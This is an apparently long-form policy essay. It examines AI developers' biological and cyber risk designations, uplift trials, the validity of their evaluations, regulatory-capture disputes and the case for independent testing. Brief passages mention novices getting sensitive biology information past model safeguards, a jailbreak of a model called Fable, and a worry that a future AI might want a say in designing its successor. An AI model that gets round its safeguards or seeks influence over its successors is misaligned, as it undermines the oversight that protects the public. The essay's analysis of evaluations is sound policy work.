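The Chamber of Progress had complained to California's Assembly about investigations that rest on assumptions about what a model might enable. Three weeks after Anthropic applied ASL-3, Ho and Berg (2025) made a more careful version of this point for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They concluded that the companies' tests showed only that it was plausible that a language model could enable an amateur to develop a bioweapon, and were not strong evidence that it could. Anyone who cites ASL-3 as proof that a model can do this is therefore claiming more than Anthropic did.

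Anthropic's bioweapons trial shows how close the safety tier decision was. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, gave the control group's plans an average score of 25 percent, compared with 42 percent for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated the uplift by dividing each model group's score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

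Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable and thought 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was therefore in the acceptable range. The company judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", which was sensible with such small groups. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been above 2.8. However, every participant made errors that Deloitte counted as critical failures.

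Other tests gave mixed results. On one long virology task, Opus 4's best result in five attempts was 83 percent, just above the 80 percent at which Anthropic would count the capability as present. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, far fewer than the 27 that would have concerned Anthropic and one fewer than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Results like these justify saying that a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out, but they do not show that the model has it.

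Researchers, like politicians, have left out Anthropic's caveats. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic's trials "demonstrated notable uplift on bioweapons acquisition" and that this had contributed to the ASL-3 designation. They did not mention that the designation was precautionary or that the uplift had fallen below Anthropic's own threshold. Each part of their sentence is defensible, but as a whole it reads as if the trials had established that ASL-3 was required.

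Supporters of regulation can answer that lawmakers may reasonably act on a risk that nobody has ruled out. Anthropic follows the same rule in its own policy. Ho and Berg, who thought the evidence was weak, still considered the company "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. Anthropic described AI-assisted biological attacks as unlikely but potentially very severe, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the risk was.

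In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* told Congress that AI could increase a person's biological knowledge or skills, but that biological designs produced by AI might not work. The brief also describes a White House policy from earlier that month that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check the customer and the order. This rule is useful whether a would-be attacker learned from Claude or from a textbook, so its value does not depend on what ASL-3 proved. It is also close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

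The reply works for the danger claim, but less well for the speed claim. A company finds it harder to rule out a capability when its tests are poor, so a series of precautionary designations may partly show that the tests are becoming less useful. Anthropic ran into this problem again when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a different threshold. It wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

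The reply gives almost no support to the AGI claim, because failing to rule out that a model could help with a bioweapon is different from failing to rule out a system that can do nearly everything people can. A legislator may think the possibility of such a system also deserves a precaution, but needs separate evidence that the possibility is serious.

None of this applies to Astra once OpenAI had confirmed its Critical designation.

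### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology result that California's working group cited came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. SecureBio tried to write questions whose answers were not online. In the hardest version, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, reports that the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

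Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. The all-or-nothing scoring probably explains part of that low score, so the average doesn't mean that virologists fail at four-fifths of their work.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the virologists' average, and Anthropic still released it under ASL-2. By May 2025, Anthropic considered the test saturated because every model it compared had passed the human baseline. Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower than its predecessor. A legislator who treats beating virologists on this test as a sign that a model can help build a weapon has to explain why Anthropic left both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower tier.

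Ho and Berg examined the biology evaluations of eight developers and found that automatically graded tests made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. A poor score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. They thought the Virology Capabilities Test was much more informative than the other common tests because it asks about practical know-how that would matter for making a virus.

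Critics also complained that Anthropic had not published the rubric for its bioweapons trial. The trial's upper threshold was five times the control group's score of 25 percent, or 125 percent, which nobody could reach unless the scale went above 100. Some secrecy keeps useful information from attackers, but it is hard to see how knowing the maximum score would help them.

Outsiders also could not compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. When Anthropic and OpenAI each announce a biology designation, the announcements do not show which model would help a novice more.

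In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), including Kapoor, turned this kind of criticism into advice for governments. They urged policymakers to support precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm, and experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. They also urged them not to rely on or require assessments that lacked validity or rigour.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* agreed that trials with people doing biological tasks would be the strongest evidence, but defended other tests as an important step below them. This defence is reasonable as long as speakers make clear which kind of evidence they are citing.

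### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a trial of the kind the critics wanted. It brought 153 people with little experience of lab work into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

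Participants had to work out how to do five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, without a protocol or a list of materials to use. The available models included Claude Opus 4 and ran without safety classifiers, so the trial was a fairly direct test of the concern behind ASL-3.

Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

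So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its planners had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A critic who cites 5.2 and 6.6 percent as proof that the models were harmless therefore overstates the evidence, as does a politician who drops "cannot rule out" and presents the risk as established.

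Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with tasks done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. Almost 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which supports one premise of the danger claim, that safeguards will sometimes fail.

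| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | Newest models used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 | Basic laboratory protocols | No evidence of uplift | A 2024 version of Claude |
| Anthropic, published May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | A written plan for acquiring a bioweapon | 63 percent against 25 percent | Claude Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, published February 2026 | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | Claude Opus 4, which few participants used |
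| Hong and colleagues, summer 2025 | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2 percent against 6.6 percent completed the core tasks | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, available only late in the trial |

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with hands-on laboratory work. This weakens the case for citing the written trial behind ASL-3 as evidence of what a terrorist could build.

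### Results that newer models have overtaken

Newer models have made reassuring trial results out of date before. Anthropic cited a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without language models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift from Claude 3. Results for Claude Opus 4 superseded both findings in May 2025, at least for written plans.

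The laboratory trial may be following the same pattern. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a new analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, looks at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them in the laboratory. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces but only 12 had finished the task, so the difficulty seemed to be the manual work.

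But the participants' notebooks showed that many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and the 12 who finished were 41 percent of that group. The language models had often given bad advice at a step that involved no handwork. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

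This makes the 2025 trial poor evidence about current models, but it doesn't measure how well novices would do with them. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that future trials could find more uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance removes one obstacle, but the user still has to carry out the steps.

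SecureBio's scientists think people overrate the remaining obstacle, tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. SecureBio has a professional interest in this argument because it designs tests of what models know. But the 2025 trial offers some support, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, which many people had expected to require a mentor.

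Some objections remain even as models improve. Ho and Berg pointed out that a virology laboratory is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention, and Active Site had provided one to all its participants. The newest company tests still do not measure the difficulty of getting a laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner 2026) described an evaluation of how much laboratory work Astra could do on its own in a simulated laboratory.

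This complaint applies much less to cybersecurity tests, because breaking into real software in a test is close to breaking into it in an attack.

### Low marks for the safety frameworks

Even a good test needs a sensible threshold and a company committed to a response. In late 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

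Scores were especially low in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds and matters most for designations. Even that imaginary best company would have scored only 28 percent there. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. A legislator may therefore learn from a designation that a model has reached the company's threshold, but not how much danger the company thinks lies beyond it.

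These grades also have limits. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and acknowledged that the scoring involved judgement. They also thought low marks might be natural in an industry much younger than aviation. The grades are out of date for at least one company, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

Low marks for voluntary frameworks strengthen the case for legal standards, but those standards also need tests that work. The Institute for Security and Technology warned, in a paper for Congress on OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal rules, that there were no agreed methods for evaluating AI capabilities in cybersecurity or CBRN weapons. The proposal used "severe risk" as a legal trigger without defining it, and left a federal agency to develop the methods later with the companies it would be evaluating. If Congress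 overrode state laws before those methods existed, the country could lose the state rules without having working federal ones. The institute suggested that, because there were only about five leading developers to assess, the government might do the testing faster and more independently than private assessors.

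## Critics who said the warnings serve the companies

Most critics of the tests assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI believed their own warnings. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, suspected a commercial motive. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that serve a company at the expense of its competitors and the public.

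Critics argue that when a developer announces that its model is dangerous, customers and investors conclude that it must also be powerful, and worried legislators pass strict rules. They say the developer can comply cheaply because it already employs testers, lawyers and security staff, but a startup may struggle, and a company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, may be unable to comply at all. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, summarised Sacks's version of the argument as the claim that Anthropic uses fear to win regulation that "only Anthropic can easily comply with".

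Sacks was making this argument long before any developer had made a designation. Kahn (2026) reports in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* that Sacks warned on his podcast in 2023 that leading laboratories would push for rules only they could meet. JD Vance, then a senator, said much the same at a hearing in July 2024. The argument can hold even if a company sincerely fears its own product, because a rule can still hurt the company's rivals. The laws a company asks for are therefore better evidence than guesses about its motives.

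### Sacks, Clark and Amodei in October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given in Berkeley (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that this time they are alive. He pointed to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported a jump in situational awareness, meaning signs that a model recognises what it is and what is happening to it. He also described a decade of watching models improve as developers gave them more computing power. He counted himself among the optimists who think AGI is possible and might arrive soon.

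This is close to an AGI claim, and Clark based it partly on a system card, but he did not mention a safety tier. He also said he could not rule out that a future system would want a say in designing its successor. Anthropic had used almost the same words about ASL-3, but Clark did not base his statement on a threshold or test.

Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was attacking a speech and a lobbying record rather than a safety tier designation.

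Someone looking for a strategy could find a hint of one in Clark's remark in the speech that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". But his request was modest. He wanted the public to force companies to release data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He was trying more to make peace than to answer the accusation. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) answered it a week later. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added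 that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. He preferred a federal standard, but wrote that "AI is moving so fast that we can't wait for Congress to act". He cited no safety tier designation or test result to support this claim about speed.

Amodei's reply answers the complaint about startups well. Sacks's phrase "principally responsible" was also an exaggeration, since Scott Wiener and Alex Bores were both writing AI bills in 2024. Sacks could have made a better argument from SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety policy. Anthropic already had one, so complying took it less work than it would take a large rival without one. But any company that adopts a precaution early gains this advantage if the precaution later becomes law, whatever its reasons for adopting it.

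### Yann LeCun's criticism

In November 2025 Anthropic reported the spying campaign that Logan Graham described to Congress a month later. Attackers had used Claude to do most of the work. The Decoder reported that Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* also quoted LeCun as accusing those people of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

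LeCun was criticising an incident report, not ASL-3. Some security specialists also criticised the report. One consultant quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic had not given defenders any indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would help them recognise the same attackers. This is a fair complaint about how useful the report was and how easily outsiders could check it, but it is not evidence that Anthropic invented the attack.

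The attackers had used a closed model, so the incident gave Murphy no direct reason to restrict open ones. But Anthropic could detect the attackers because it can see how people use Claude, and nobody can monitor how a stranger uses a downloaded model. LeCun therefore had some reason to expect that others would use the report against open models. He offered much less support for his claim about motive, and Meta, which had released its Llama models openly, had an interest in the outcome too.

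In January 2026, Yann LeCun argued that governments should regulate AI where people deploy it with large effects. "Do not regulate research and development," he said in remarks published by the CFA Institute (2026), because such rules create "regulatory capture by big tech". A safety tier rates a model before anyone has put it to a particular use, so a law based on tiers would intervene earlier than LeCun thinks it should.

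By autumn 2026, LeCun was making two accusations against Amodei that were hard to reconcile. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he considered Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believed his own warnings. On 22 November, replying to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, LeCun wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). Someone who hypes dangers to gain control need not believe in them. The testimony concerned open models in general and predated every designation.

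### The open-weight letter of July 2026

The dispute spread across the industry after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of training their models on the outputs of American models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

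Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions, followed two days later. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 corporate signatories, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had just broken into. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that had not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

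The letter does not mention safety tiers, but its signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", a standard that a precautionary designation cannot meet. OpenAI signed the letter, and within two weeks it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability. These positions are compatible if OpenAI thinks a company may act on a suspicion but a government should wait for more evidence.

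Amodei answered on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He conceded that one would protect American developers from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or hackers, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. He also doubted that openness necessarily favours defenders. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years.

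The same tests could still affect developers unequally. An open-weight developer cannot meet the requirements of ASL-3, because it gives the weights away and users can remove the filters. If a legislature copied ASL-3 into law, it would forbid the open release of any model above the threshold, even if the statute never mentioned open weights. But Amodei wrote that tests should establish whether open models can be made safe enough, and he pointed to research on new training methods. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible but thought restricted access might favour large companies. It recommended rules based on capability and enforceable controls instead of openness alone.

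### What a designation costs and what it may gain

Anthropic's critics often treat everything the company does about safety as a single campaign. The drawbacks and benefits look different when the effects of designations are considered separately from those of other warnings.

| Effect on the developer | Example | Result of a designation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed release | 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its launch | Largely |
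| Blocked requests | ASL-3 filters that sometimes stop legitimate questions | Yes |
| Security spending | More than 100 controls to protect Claude Opus 4 | Yes |
| Government restrictions | Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks | No; officials acted after a jailbreak |
| Prestige and publicity | News coverage of ASL-3, Mythos and Astra | Partly |
| Investment | Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026 | No clear link |

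The government restrictions are the best evidence against the idea that warnings are free advertising. In June 2026, after someone bypassed Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, and the company had to switch the models off for everyone. According to Kahn, an administration official told Politico that a company could not tell everyone "your product might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay out of it. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos had made the order easier to justify.

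Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was less serious than officials thought. That could look self-serving, since the company had emphasised danger when it, rather than the government, controlled access. But more than 100 independent security experts signed a letter calling for the restrictions to be lifted, which suggests that Anthropic was probably right about the jailbreak.

The financial gains are harder to trace to the warnings. Smith (2025) put Anthropic's value at $183 billion in November 2025, and it had risen more than fivefold by May 2026. The company's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. Kahn attributed the growth partly to demand for its coding tools. Investors had good reason to value the company highly even without any warning about bioweapons.

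The suspicion that the warnings are marketing is strongest for Mythos, which Anthropic withheld without citing a tier and offered to about 40 handpicked companies, according to Small (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman compared this to announcing a bomb and selling shelters "for $100 million", but only to chosen customers. In the same remarks, reported in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman was a competitor, and four months later OpenAI held back a model for similar reasons.

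According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, Joe Lonsdale warned in September 2026 that the regulations Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly. His criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interested, because he has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit from an oligopoly that included it. His concern was the companies' regulatory approach, not a particular tier.

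Each designation also brought less publicity as High ratings became routine, but OpenAI still had to maintain the safeguards. A company that made designations only for attention would have had little reason to continue.

### The lobbying record

If Sacks is right, developers that warn loudly should also lobby for rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. Anthropic's proposals mostly exempt those rivals. Both SB 53 and the company's June 2026 plan for mandatory tests, which applied only to large developers, exempted them. Kahn quoted Amodei as saying that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. But these exemptions do not help a wealthy open-weight rival such as Meta, and the charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for competitors of that size.

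The charge does not fit OpenAI well. It designated ChatGPT agent High in biology in July 2025, but Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back SB 53 that year. A year later, the two companies endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI's version had none of these provisions, according to Axios. By then OpenAI was treating its models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, yet it backed the weaker version. AI companies had also helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that set out to defeat Bores.

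This record suggests a different self-interested motive from the one Sacks described. A company that rates its own models and adds safeguards can argue that it needs little supervision, so a designation may help it avoid a strict law. OpenAI's conduct is not conclusive either, because endorsing a weaker bill is different from campaigning against a stronger one. In September 2026 the company also asked Congress for mandatory national rules that included independent assessment.

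### Companies that grade themselves

Safety advocates worry about the opposite problem, that companies will say too little. Because developers assign their own designations, any burden a designation brings gives them a reason to delay it, as some outside experts suspected OpenAI of doing before the Hugging Face breach. In April 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful, and that the federal government required no transparency.

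A company can also change the scale. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped both ASL-4 and its conditional commitment to pause training. Less than seven weeks later, it announced that Mythos was too dangerous to offer to the public. Anthropic had expected to need ASL-4 for models that seriously threatened national security, and a model that might attack power grids is at least a candidate. Legislators could have asked whether Mythos was ASL-4 under the old policy, but the new policy had no such level.

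An advocate can accept Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite and still object that the company changed a threshold it was approaching. The rewrite also fits poorly with Sacks's theory, because a company that profits from alarming ratings would be unlikely to abolish the next one.

### The case for outside testers

An outsider who repeated Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4 could have found that the company had exaggerated the danger or understated it. Both complaints therefore support independent testing, although the people making them want different laws. Safety advocates generally want mandatory audits, and some want the government to be able to stop a release. The signatories of the July letter wanted public investment in shared evaluation tools and no premature restrictions on open models.

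Sacks objected to any agency regulating AI, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China. Kahn replied that San Francisco still had more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. His comparison addresses the concern that regulation eliminates competition, but not the concern about delay, because a restaurant loses less by opening a month late than a developer might by releasing a model a month late.

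The testers would also need to be independent of the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US government's AI Safety Institute under President Biden, later joined Anthropic. Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined as well. He was one of the three leaders of the California working group that had cited the ASL-3 decision. Neither move shows that their earlier work was biased, but officials who hope to work for a company may hesitate to contradict its ratings. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce that risk.

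A deadline for the tests could meet part of Sacks's objection. If the testers had not finished by then, the developer could release its model anyway. Safety advocates would probably want a model that its own developer had rated Critical to be held back until the tests were finished.
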